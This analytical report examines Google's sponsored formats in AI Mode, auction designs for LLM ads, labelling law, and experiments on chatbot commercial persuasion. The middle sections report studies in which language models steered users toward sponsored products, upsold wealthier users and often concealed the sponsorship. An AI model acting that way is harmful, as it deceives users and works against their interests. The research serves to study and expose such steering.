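|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Offers | Product viewer, and since May the answer itself | The retailer sets the deals, Gemini may combine them | Google's estimate of purchase intent | "Sponsored deal" |
| Sponsored stores | The product panel that opens from an answer | Probably the retailer, through its feed | Opening the panel | "Sponsored stores" |
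| Shopping carousels | Inside the answer or below it | The feed fills the cards, the heading reads like AI Mode | A search or conversation with "commercial relevance" | "Sponsored" |
| Text-link ads (September test) | In a block that looks like an ordinary answer | Apparently Gemini | Not disclosed | "Sponsored", above the block |
| Conversational Discovery ads | In AI Mode, as a reply to the question | Gemini, which also adds an explainer | A specific question the product might answer | "Sponsored" |
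| Highlighted Answers | As an entry in a list of recommendations | The advertiser, plus an explainer by Gemini | A request that produces such a list | "Sponsored" |
| Ads in follow-up turns | With the answer to a later question | Depends on the format | A later question with commercial relevance, US only | "Sponsored" |

*How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* (Adam, 2026) explains that AI Mode builds shopping ads from the retailer's Merchant Center feed. The retailer therefore controls the product data used in the ad card, but apparently doesn't write the sentence above it.

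Google labels all of these formats, but some would be hard to recognise as ads without the label. A row of product cards below an answer would still look like advertising. In a Highlighted Answer, however, the ad might be the third entry in a list of language apps, and only the word "Sponsored" distinguishes it from a recommendation (PPC Land, 2026). The text-link ads are even harder to recognise because they look like AI Mode's normal prose and links. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, found them too similar to organic answers but doubted they would get more clicks, since people tend not to click links in AI answers.

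In October, Google also tested carousels that mix ads with organic products under the headings "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, who has written more than 39,000 articles for a site about search, couldn't tell from the screenshots whether "All products" included ads. A Google spokesperson replied that every sponsored listing has a label. That may well be true, but the "All products" heading will probably still confuse shoppers, since it confused a specialist.

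### More countries, and more turns

On 28 October, Google extended ads in AI Mode to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Rijo (2026) notes in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* that Google had brought ads to AI Overviews in the same ten countries, plus Indonesia, in December 2025. Google planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of 2026.

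In the US, the same announcement introduced "multiturn ads", which appear when someone asks a follow-up question. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, tried them on 6 November by asking which foldable phone to get. AI Mode listed five phones from Samsung, Apple, Google and Motorola, and asked whether the user had an iPhone or an Android phone. Four sponsored products appeared below the answer, from only two of those brands. Three were versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold8, and the fourth was a Motorola phone that the answer hadn't listed.

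*Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a follow-up question about whether Apple's foldable phone needs a case. AI Mode recommended a case, listed two by Apple and named two other makers. The first ad below the answer was for a $45.99 case by Vyrloom, a brand the answer hadn't mentioned. More ads appeared on the third and fourth follow-ups.

AI Mode's question about the user's phone was sensible, and a good salesperson would ask it too. But now that ads can appear on later turns, each reply from the user also gives Google another place to show them. Because Google designs AI Mode, it influences how often answers end with a question.

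### The golf shoe answer

On 12 November, the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted two screenshots of a conversation with AI Mode about FootJoy golf shoes. As Rijo describes it, AI Mode mentioned a waterproof leather upper and replaceable spikes, then asked about sizing, width, spikes and material instead of recommending a pair.

A block labelled "Sponsored" appeared directly below these questions. Its heading followed on from the conversation, mentioning "these walking models" and options "available from local retailers". Below the heading were four shoes, priced from $89.98 to $139.99, from Dick's Sporting Goods, Golf Galaxy, Golf Headquarters and Worldwide Golf Shops.

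Someone reading quickly could easily mistake the heading for the next line of AI Mode's advice. It also calls the shops "local", but only the first two cards give a location, both in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The other two shops may also be nearby, but the shopper can't tell, and probably no one at either shop wrote or approved the word "local".

All four cards showed a sale price next to a crossed-out original. These were apparently ordinary markdowns open to anyone, not Direct Offers. If Google put a Direct Offer in the same block, shoppers would have to know what "Sponsored deal" means to tell the private discount from the public ones.

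The second screenshot showed the answer's source cards. In an AI answer, these usually link to websites where a reader can check what the model wrote. Here, each card had Google's name and logo and came from the Shopping Graph, and clicking one opened a product panel with sponsored stores. One card included the phrase "Our softest foam", which must have come from FootJoy or a shop, since Google doesn't make golf shoes. A shopper looking for evidence that the shoes are comfortable would have found a seller's own description under Google's logo, along with more ads.

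This is a bigger problem than the ad block, which is labelled. The source cards aren't ads and don't need a label, but they don't independently support the answer. However, a product panel is a reasonable place to look up prices and sizes, and its sponsored stores mostly affect where people buy the shoes, not which shoes they choose. Two screenshots also can't show how often this happens. Gabe had already spotted sponsored stores in March.

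### The "independent AI explainer"

Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers both include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer". Gemini evaluates information about the product and writes a short text that appears beside the advertiser's material. Google says this "ensures transparency and builds trust".

In Google's example, someone wants their home to smell like a spa without much upkeep. If the ad is for a scent diffuser, Gemini writes both the ad, which highlights the features relevant to this request, and the independent assessment of the diffuser.

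The explainer is independent of the advertiser in that the advertiser can't write it, and PPC Land rightly points out that this gives advertisers less control. But it isn't independent of Google, which sells the ad and, under the usual cost-per-click pricing, earns nothing unless someone clicks. If the diffuser needs refilling every three days, a person who asked for low maintenance would want to know, but telling them would probably lose Google the click.

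Google has reasons to be honest. People who buy a bad diffuser on AI Mode's advice may trust it less, and advertisers don't want products returned. But that loss of trust would hurt Google slowly, while a click earns it money immediately. The May announcement doesn't say whether an explainer may point out a drawback or a better rival product.

The same announcement also weakens the case for independence. AI-powered Shopping ads, a format for ordinary search, come with a Gemini explainer too, which Google says is meant to highlight why the advertiser's product "may be the right choice". Google doesn't call this explainer independent, but shoppers who see both kinds are unlikely to be able to tell that only one is supposed to be an independent assessment.

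An outside researcher could test the claim at fairly low cost by collecting Gemini's descriptions of 100 products, both as ads and as organic results for similar questions, and counting how often each version mentions a drawback. Similar counts would be good evidence that the ad descriptions are "independent". Until someone runs this test, it is more accurate to call them "written by Google".

### How an auction picks an ad

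In ordinary search, advertisers compete in an auction each time someone enters a query their ads could match. Google orders the ads by a score called Ad Rank, whose main components include the bid and the quality of the ad and website, according to Google's *The ad auction*. Google's *Ad Rank* lists other factors, such as the person's location and device, the time of the search, and the other ads and results on the page. Google doesn't publish the full formula.

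A simplified version of Ad Rank multiplies the bid by a quality score. Suppose one rug shop bids $2 for a click and its ad has a quality score of 0.3, while another bids $1 and has a quality score of 0.9. The products are 0.6 and 0.9, so the second shop wins with half the bid. In a textbook auction, it pays just enough to keep its place, 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 67 cents. Google's real pricing is more complicated, but *About Ad Rank* confirms that better ads often cost less per click.

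This works well when there are fixed places to sell. *LLM-Auction* (2025) notes that companies have mostly kept to this approach by attaching ad slots to the AI's answer. Researchers have also designed auctions for ads inside the text, where the number of places isn't fixed and an ad can change the sentences around it.

An early design came from Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up relevant documents and a language model uses them to write its answer. Here the system looks up ads instead. It divides the answer into segments, such as paragraphs, and picks an ad for each one at random, with these odds:

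chance of an ad = (its bid × its relevance) ÷ (the sum of bid × relevance over all ads)

If relevance replaces quality in the example, the two rug shops again score 0.6 and 0.9. The $2 bidder, whose ad is less relevant, would always lose the ordinary auction at these bids. Here its ad has a 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 40% chance of appearing, and the $1 bidder's ad has a 60% chance. If the $2 bidder raises its bid to $5, its chance rises to 62.5%.

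To produce these odds, the system multiplies each score by a random number and picks the highest result. For each click, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, so advertisers gain nothing by misstating what a click is worth to them. Hajiaghayi and colleagues took the random rule from retrieval-augmented generation and found that it balances efficiency against fairness to advertisers, on a measure of welfare that falls to zero if any ad has no chance of being picked.

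That is less obviously fair to the reader. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, object that the 2024 design draws only on ads, so an irrelevant one can end up in the text. They let ad-free content compete as well, and admit an ad only if its bid times its relevance reaches a minimum that depends on how useful the ad-free content is. If that minimum were 0.75, the less relevant rug shop would have to bid at least $2.50, so its $2 bid would fail. The more relevant shop would need to bid only about 83 cents, so its $1 bid would pass. But the platform has to decide how highly to value ad-free content, and if it sets that value low, nearly every ad gets in.

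*LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to judge relevance. A quick text comparison first narrows the list of ads, and the model then scores the remaining ads along with the option of showing none. In tests with 100 invented advertisers, text comparison alone picked the right ad at most 63% of the time, while a small language model that scored every ad did so 73% of the time. The model helped most when users had described what they didn't want.

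However, a high enough bid can place an ad in an answer even when the model scores showing no ad highest. The no-ad option has a fixed bid of 1, so a score of 0.8 gives it a total of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A mattress ad with a score of only 0.15 would beat it if the shop bid 6, because 0.15 × 6 = 0.9.

### What Google has disclosed, and what advertisers control

None of these papers shows how AI Mode works. Sébastien Lahaie, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, worked at Google Research, but this isn't evidence that Google uses the design.

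The most specific public account is Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, a help page that Google expanded in October to include AI Mode. According to the earlier version, an ad inside an AI Overview must win the auction and fit both the question and the answer. For example, if someone asks why their pool is green and the overview suggests vacuuming it, Google can show an ad for pool vacuums, even though the question wasn't about shopping.

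This implies that the answer is written before Google chooses the ad, so the answer can't favour that ad. The same may not hold in AI Mode. In a Conversational Discovery ad, Gemini writes the text to present a particular product. On a follow-up turn, an earlier ad is already on the screen, and Google hasn't explained whether it affects Gemini's next answer.

Google also hasn't disclosed how a Direct Offer competes with an ordinary carousel for the same space, or whether the size of the discount affects the outcome. The analysis that Southern reported found that AI Mode rarely cited advertisers as sources. That is consistent with Google's separation of ads from answers, but it is only weak evidence that advertisers get no better treatment, because answers about products may cite reviews more often than shops anyway.

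Advertisers have little control over where their ads appear. They can't withdraw campaigns from AI Mode alone, and they get no figures for each turn of a conversation, as Rijo reports. A rug shop, for example, can't tell whether its ad works better after the first question or the fourth.

Keywords give advertisers some control over where their ads appear. Since October, exact and phrase match keywords have been able to trigger ads in AI Mode on directly commercial queries, such as "pool vacuum cleaners", but not on broader questions, according to the help text that Schwartz quotes. A pool shop that uses only these keywords should therefore not have its ads shown in the conversation about green water. Shopping and Performance Max campaigns don't offer this control because they don't rely on chosen keywords. Advertisers can improve their feeds and, since February, set guidelines for AI-written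 ad text in some campaigns, but they can't edit the explainer.

### Where other assistants draw the line

Google's rivals separate ads from answers in different ways. The dates in this table matter because some of the statements are fairly old and a company can change its rules at any time.

| Assistant | Ads? | Relation to the answer | Stated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the free and Go plans | Below the answer, labelled, with a promise that ads don't influence answers | January 2026 |
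| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Below the answer, labelled, with a line from Copilot that links the ad to the conversation | October 2024 |
| Amazon's shopping assistant | Yes | In the chat, where the assistant may write text to go with the ad | September 2024 |
| Gemini app | No | Google had no plans for ads | January 2026 |
| Claude | No | Anthropic rules out sponsored links and paid influence on answers | February 2026 |

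OpenAI's rule would allow a format like the carousel below the phone answer, but is hard to reconcile with a Highlighted Answer, where the ad is one of the recommendations. OpenAI also said it would not show ads to users under 18 or near topics such as health and politics. Google's help page had a similar but longer list of excluded subjects for AI Overviews, including alcohol, gambling and finance.

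Copilot's linking line raises the same problem as the golf shoe heading, because the assistant's text for the ad is written in the same voice as its answers. Amazon went further in late 2025 when it introduced sponsored prompts, which are ads in the form of suggested questions about a product. A shopper who taps one gets an AI-written reply. People on Amazon at least know they are on a shopping site, whereas people often come to Google before they have decided to buy anything.

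Under Google's January position, someone who asked the same question about rugs in AI Mode and in the Gemini app could see ads only in AI Mode, although both use Gemini models and support native checkout.

Anthropic has the strictest rule of the five. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to steer conversations towards purchases, and said it would explain why if it ever changed the rule. The rule costs Anthropic less than it would cost Google, because Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers.

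### Labelling law in the United States and the EU

The main federal rule on ad labelling in the US is the general ban on deceptive practices, which the FTC enforces. In 2013, FTC staff wrote to Google and other search engines, asking them to label paid results with unambiguous wording that is large enough to notice and close to the ads. Staff said the same principle would apply whatever form search took in future, and they applied it to generative AI in a 2023 blog post. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency has read the law.

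The golf shoe block does fairly well by the 2013 standard because the word "Sponsored" is directly above the ads. Its heading, a sentence in the assistant's voice, is more open to challenge. In a 2015 policy statement, the FTC said that it considers an ad's overall impression, and that an ad's format can deceive people even if every claim in it is true. A regulator could argue that the heading makes the label less effective. Google would answer that the label comes first and the heading is inside the labelled block, which is probably enough under current guidance.

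Google's use of the word "independent" may create more legal risk than its ad label. In 2020, the comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC accused it of calling its rankings of financial products objective while selling the top places. Google, by contrast, labels its ads and used the word "independent" in a post aimed at advertisers. If shoppers also saw that word beside an explainer, Google would need evidence to support it.

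No EU country is on Google's list of countries where ads can appear in AI Mode, so EU law matters mainly if Google later launches them in the EU. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid ads or payment for a higher ranking. The directive lists this practice as always unfair, so regulators wouldn't have to prove that an unlabelled ad had changed anyone's decision.

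Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to show people that something is an ad, who is behind it and the main reasons they are seeing it. For a Direct Offer, that would mean telling shoppers why they got the discount, which the label "Sponsored deal" doesn't do. It isn't clear whether Article 26 would apply to a shopping ad inside AI Mode, because the EU classes Google Shopping as an online platform but Google Search as a search engine.

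Article 39 clearly applies to Google Search. It requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a public archive of their ads, including what each ad contained. If Gemini writes a new version of an ad for every question, Google would have to store every version, or the archive wouldn't show what a particular shopper had read.

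## How sponsored answers affect what people choose

Labelling rules are based on the assumption that people judge a suggestion more carefully once they know someone paid for it. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by putting ads into chatbots' answers and recording what people notice and choose. None of the experiments below took place in AI Mode. The few figures Google has published look much more reassuring, but they measure different things.

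### Who notices the ad

In an early study, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked product placements into its replies. The software sorted each request into one of 576 topics, estimated the user's interests and personality from the chat, and picked one of ten products at random to imitate an ad auction. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. They did everyday online tasks without knowing the experiment was about advertising, according to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026).

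Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads. The groups had only about 60 people each, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some participants saw that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't think of it as an ad. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, while those who got the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy. The disclosure was in the bottom right corner of the screen, whereas Google puts "Sponsored" directly above its ads, so fewer people would probably miss Google's label.

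Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a much larger experiment and measured choices as well as opinions. They asked 2,012 Americans who often read e-books to pick one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

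| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

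A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no steering scored zero, and they accounted for most of the zeros. When the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, only 22.3% of participants reported any steering, but 80.1% of the books those participants named were sponsored.

The 35.1% for labelled ads probably understates how many people saw the labels. The survey question was about bias, and someone can read "Sponsored", take it for an ordinary ad and still consider the chatbot fair.

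### A conversation compared with a list

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised the rate at which people picked sponsored books by only 4.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the model to promote the books raised it by another 34.4 points. So a chatbot does little to steer people toward sponsored products unless it is told to promote them.

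AI Mode's ads include both kinds. A carousel of product cards below an answer is closest to the neutral chatbot, while an ad that Gemini writes to fit the shopper's question is closer to the promoting one. However, nobody outside Google knows what instructions Gemini follows when it writes these ads.

The models promoted sponsored books partly through how they described the others. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached warnings to the unsponsored books. Those warnings were the tactic most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book, followed by unenthusiastic descriptions of the unsponsored ones. The models rarely made things up. The experiment didn't control which tactics the models used, so these links don't prove that the warnings caused the choices. Still, a regulator who reads only the labelled ad could miss much of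 the persuasion, which may be in the unlabelled text about rival products.

Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone $1 in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. They conclude that the chatbot had created real conviction, since people it had steered valued their books as much as anyone else did. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so most participants can't have cared much about their choice. A shopper spending $300 on a rug would probably be harder to steer.

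After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, they offered the dollar again, and most people who had kept their book the first time still kept it. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a chatbot that promoted books, and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop may have been due to chance.

The book experiment can't show whether steering harms people, because a randomly chosen sponsored book is as likely to be good as any other. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund cut it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but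 significantly less.

### What a label changes

In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book without the warning and labels, and 55.5% did with them. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference isn't statistically significant, but their standard errors imply a 95% range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may still reduce sponsored choices. They also recruited the two groups separately, testing the unlabelled chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled one in February. A label probably helps a little but leaves most of the chatbot's effect on choices in place.

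In the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues told some participants that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice. Similarly, these participants followed its advice just as much as the others did.

A third experiment, on politics rather than shopping, found a disclosure that works, but a prominent "AI-generated" label did not reduce the chatbot's influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it, even though nearly everyone remembered the label afterwards. People already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

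Another group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier.

It isn't clear why this disclosure halved the effect when the warning about promoted books barely reduced it. People may guard their political views more closely than their taste in novels, but the content of the disclosure probably matters too. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" learns that someone paid, but not that the model may have been instructed to praise one rug and find fault with the rest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't show which part made people wary. They also warn that the disclosure's effect may fade as people get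 used to such notices.

### What a model does for a sponsor

A model can steer users toward a more expensive sponsored product even when the company hasn't ordered it to mislead them. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants that were encouraged, but not required, to favour certain airlines. Users asked which of two flights to book, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

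Most models recommended the expensive flight more often to users who seemed rich. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of users with privileged jobs and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the widest gaps, recommending it to 74% of privileged users, while the paper gives both 27% and 0% for disadvantaged ones. The users had asked for a good flight, and the models steered those who sounded well off toward a more expensive one, though an extra $200 does hurt a rich traveller less. This is close to the upselling that Owens warned about in January, and the researchers hadn't told the models to do it.

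In another test, users asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Gemini 3 Pro brought up a sponsored alternative for 66% of the disadvantaged users and 93% of the privileged ones. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in any model's answers. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Google's labels should reduce this problem if its software adds them without relying on Gemini to mention the payment.

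When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though few stopped completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often at rates above 90%. A company therefore has to test such instructions on the exact model it uses.

Users can also partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials. Asking for a table, which took about thirty tokens (a sentence or two), defeated the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models. A table presumably helps because it puts the two prices side by side. Someone looking for a rug in AI Mode could make the same request, though it wouldn't remove the ads that Google places around the answer.

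### When software does the shopping

Ads may work differently if an AI agent makes the choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had three models each pick one of eight products. They randomized the positions, prices, ratings and tags, so any consistent difference in the choices must come from those changes. The table shows how the changes affect a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

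| Agent | With a "Sponsored" tag | With an "Overall Pick" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored" and much more likely to choose those the shop itself endorsed. With the "Overall Pick" tag, a seller could raise a product's price by 138% and Gemini would still choose it as often as without the tag. An ad can still benefit from a better position, since moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of being chosen by Gemini slightly more than the "Sponsored" tag lowered it.

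The same results give a rough idea of how an agent would respond to a Direct Offer. The model that Allouah and colleagues fitted multiplies a product's odds by a factor for each change. For Gemini, a 20% price cut multiplies them by 0.8^(−2.19), or about 1.63, and the tag by about 0.77. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111:

0.111 × 1.63 × 0.77 ≈ 0.139

That is a chance of about 12%. The same method gives 11% for GPT-4.1 and 12% for Claude. The discount makes up for the tag but adds little benefit beyond that, assuming an agent treats a private deal like any other low price.

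The agents were worse at spotting very small discounts. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o failed to choose it more than a quarter of the time. Agents made far fewer mistakes with a 10% discount, so they should rarely miss one of 20%. But Direct Offers go to shoppers in AI Mode, so an outside agent that reads only the rug shop's public product data would presumably still see $300.

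The agents were still more likely to choose endorsed products and less likely to choose those tagged as sponsored when they got a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page. UCP also gives agents structured product data, so these tendencies may well carry over. However, the three models are now old, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference for the bottom row. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) reaches a similar general conclusion using a task adapted from research on human decisions.

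### Google's own figures

In October 2026, Google said click-through rates (the share of views that lead to a click) in AI Mode were "already similar" for sponsored and organic items in product lists. Google gave no rates in the statement that Schwartz quotes. Schwartz wasn't sure about the claim and asked whether it was also true of text links, which the statement doesn't cover.

Google has also cited two surveys:

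- In her February letter, Srinivasan wrote that research had shown AI Mode to be more helpful for shopping when people can easily compare brands and stores. The footnote cites a Google study of 4,773 people in the US from late 2025, called "Sentiment and Impact of Retail Ads". Despite that title, the claim is about comparing shops and would be just as true of organic results. The letter doesn't include the questions or any results.
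- In May, Google wrote that "75% of people" make faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. This comes from an Ipsos survey that Google commissioned in December 2025, which covered 13,189 online shoppers in 25 countries. All of them already used AI Mode or AI Overviews for shopping, so the survey left out anyone who had tried these tools and given up.

The Ipsos figure provides almost no evidence about ads, because Google was showing ads in AI Mode only in the US at the time. Respondents in the other 24 countries were judging AI Mode without them. Feeling confident is also weak evidence that someone chose well. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used search, even when the chatbot was secretly promoting certain books, but they weren't more confident that their book suited them.

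### Why equal clicks don't settle it

Equal click rates on Google's ads and organic results could mean that shoppers find both equally useful. A shopper might read "Sponsored" above a washable rug, decide they want the rug anyway, and click. The rates could also be equal because shoppers never notice the label. Both explanations could be true, for different shoppers. Even if shoppers tend to avoid ads, the rates could be equal because Google puts the ads where people look first.

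Google could separate these explanations by changing two things at random. It could first show the same rug in the same position with either the normal label or a much more prominent one, and afterwards ask some shoppers which products were ads. It could then give another group no ads at all, fill the empty places with organic products, and compare what people in each group bought, what they paid and how much they returned. The results would look roughly like this:

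| | If the ads are useful | If people don't notice them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks with the normal label | Similar to organic | Similar to organic |
| Clicks with a prominent label | About the same | Lower |
| Shoppers who can say which product was an ad | Most | Few |
| Purchases compared with the group that saw no ads | As good or better | No better, perhaps worse |

Google would need to test both how labels affect clicks and whether ads change the quality of what shoppers choose. A prominent label might put people off an ad for the best rug on the page, so a drop in clicks wouldn't prove that the ad was bad. And even if shoppers who see ads end up with equally good rugs, they may not know that they are clicking on ads.

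A platform with enough users can run such a test. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment in which an app search platform randomly assigned about 5 million users to see different numbers of ads and recorded which apps they installed. This is close to the second half of the test, but the platform didn't vary the labels, so the experiment can't show whether people knew which apps were ads.

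### How close this comes to a Direct Offer

A Direct Offer gives the shopper a discount, and none of the experiments with people included one. In the flight test, the sponsored option cost almost twice as much, whereas a Direct Offer makes the sponsored rug $60 cheaper. A shopper who takes the offer may do so for a good reason, the lower price, and not because the chatbot persuaded them.

The experiments have little bearing on the January version, which appeared only after a shopper had opened a product. They are more relevant to offers in the answer itself, especially if Gemini explains why a bundle suits a busy dining room. That would be much like the labelled chatbot that got 55.5% of people to choose a sponsored book.

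A discount can mislead shoppers. Someone who sees a rug marked down from $300 to $240 may stop looking, even though another shop sells an equally good one for $220. To find out how often this happens, a researcher could show the $240 rug to three groups, as a "Sponsored deal", as an ordinary public sale and at a plain price of $240, with the $220 rug further down the page. If fewer people find the cheaper rug when they see the "Sponsored deal" than when they see the public sale, then presenting the discount as a private offer is keeping some of them from comparing prices.

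## What the tools earn Google and cost retailers

A shopper who gets a complete answer in AI Mode has little reason to click on anything. Someone might ask whether a washable rug will curl at the corners, read that a non-slip pad prevents it, and close the page. Google has then paid for the computing but earned nothing from ads billed per click. Native checkout can remove another paid click, because the shopper can buy without visiting the retailer's site. Google therefore needs ads that work inside a conversation, such as Direct Offers.

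In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users and that its responses cost Google less than at any time since launch. Google gave no figure for that cost, so outsiders can't tell how much revenue a response must bring in to cover it.

### Search revenue in 2026

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its search ads in a line called "Search and other". The last column shows Alphabet's total growth first as reported and then with exchange rates held constant.

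| Quarter of 2026 | Search and other revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Alphabet's total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60.4 billion | 19% | 22% / 19% |
| Second | $63.27 billion | 17% | 24% / 23% |
| Third | $63.35 billion | 12% | 25% / 25% |

Google's search revenue growth slowed in the second quarter after four quarters of acceleration, according to *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026). The third quarter was much worse, with search revenue barely rising from the second and coming in about $1.6 billion below analysts' expectations, according to *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (Forrester, 2026).

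On the results call of 28 October, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said strong growth in AI Mode queries had affected Search revenue because of "the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how much less an AI Mode query earns. Google responded by bringing ads in AI Mode "to more users and more queries", which fits the new countries and follow-up ads it announced the same day.

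Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since trading began in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). AI Mode is not the only likely reason for the fall. Alphabet had also spent $9.07 billion more cash than it took in, against an expected shortfall of about $2.7 billion, and its spending on data centres is still rising. The next day, one user posted a screenshot of a Chrome session in which the AI Mode button had vanished. Some outlets took this as a sign that Google was retreating, although the user still had the button on other machines.

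### How much of the slowdown comes from AI Mode

Schindler gave four reasons for the slower growth in Search between the second and third quarters:

- Exchange rates, which Schindler called the largest single cause.
- Some retailers in Asia-Pacific cut their advertising after the EU ended an exemption for low-value imports.
- Media and entertainment companies returned to normal spending after the World Cup.
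- AI Mode queries grew quickly and earned less than ordinary searches.

Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, added that Google was now comparing itself with a strong period a year earlier.

Forrester estimates that exchange rates explain one or two of the five points of growth that Search lost. Google publishes no currency-adjusted figure for Search, so the estimate assumes that Search is about as exposed to exchange rates as the rest of Alphabet. Exchange rates could be the largest of several causes and still explain well under half of the slowdown. Forrester also argues that the other causes will fade while AI Mode keeps growing. Forrester discloses running a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

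Currency added about three percentage points to Alphabet's growth in the first quarter, one in the second and nothing in the third. Subtracting those from Search's growth gives roughly 16%, 16% and 12%. On this rough measure, Search's growth didn't slow until the third quarter, when it fell sharply.

Paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months, while the average cost per click rose 4% in both periods, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Click growth in the first half must therefore have been around 12% or 13%. The slowdown shows up in the number of clicks, which exchange rates don't directly affect. Currency may still have hurt revenue if advertisers were paying more per click in their own currencies and the exchange rate hid the increase, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown.

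The filing doesn't show that AI Mode caused the missing clicks. Clicks also fall when retailers cut their ad budgets, and Google's count includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Maps and Google Play.

AI Mode reduces Search revenue only if some of its queries replace ordinary searches that would have earned more. A search that nobody would otherwise have made adds revenue even if it earns only a cent. Schindler said most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning extra searches, whereas retailers use the word to mean extra sales. Suppose that 60 of every 100 AI Mode queries are extra and the other 40 replace ordinary searches worth 5 cents each. Google loses the $2 those 40 searches would have earned, so to break even it must earn an average of 2 cents on each of the 100 queries, or 40% of the ordinary rate.

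Schindler also described many AI Mode queries as "upper funnel", meaning that people ask them before they are close to buying. That would explain why these queries earn less, and it suggests that more ad slots alone won't close the gap. Someone still working out what size of rug fits the room may not click on any ad.

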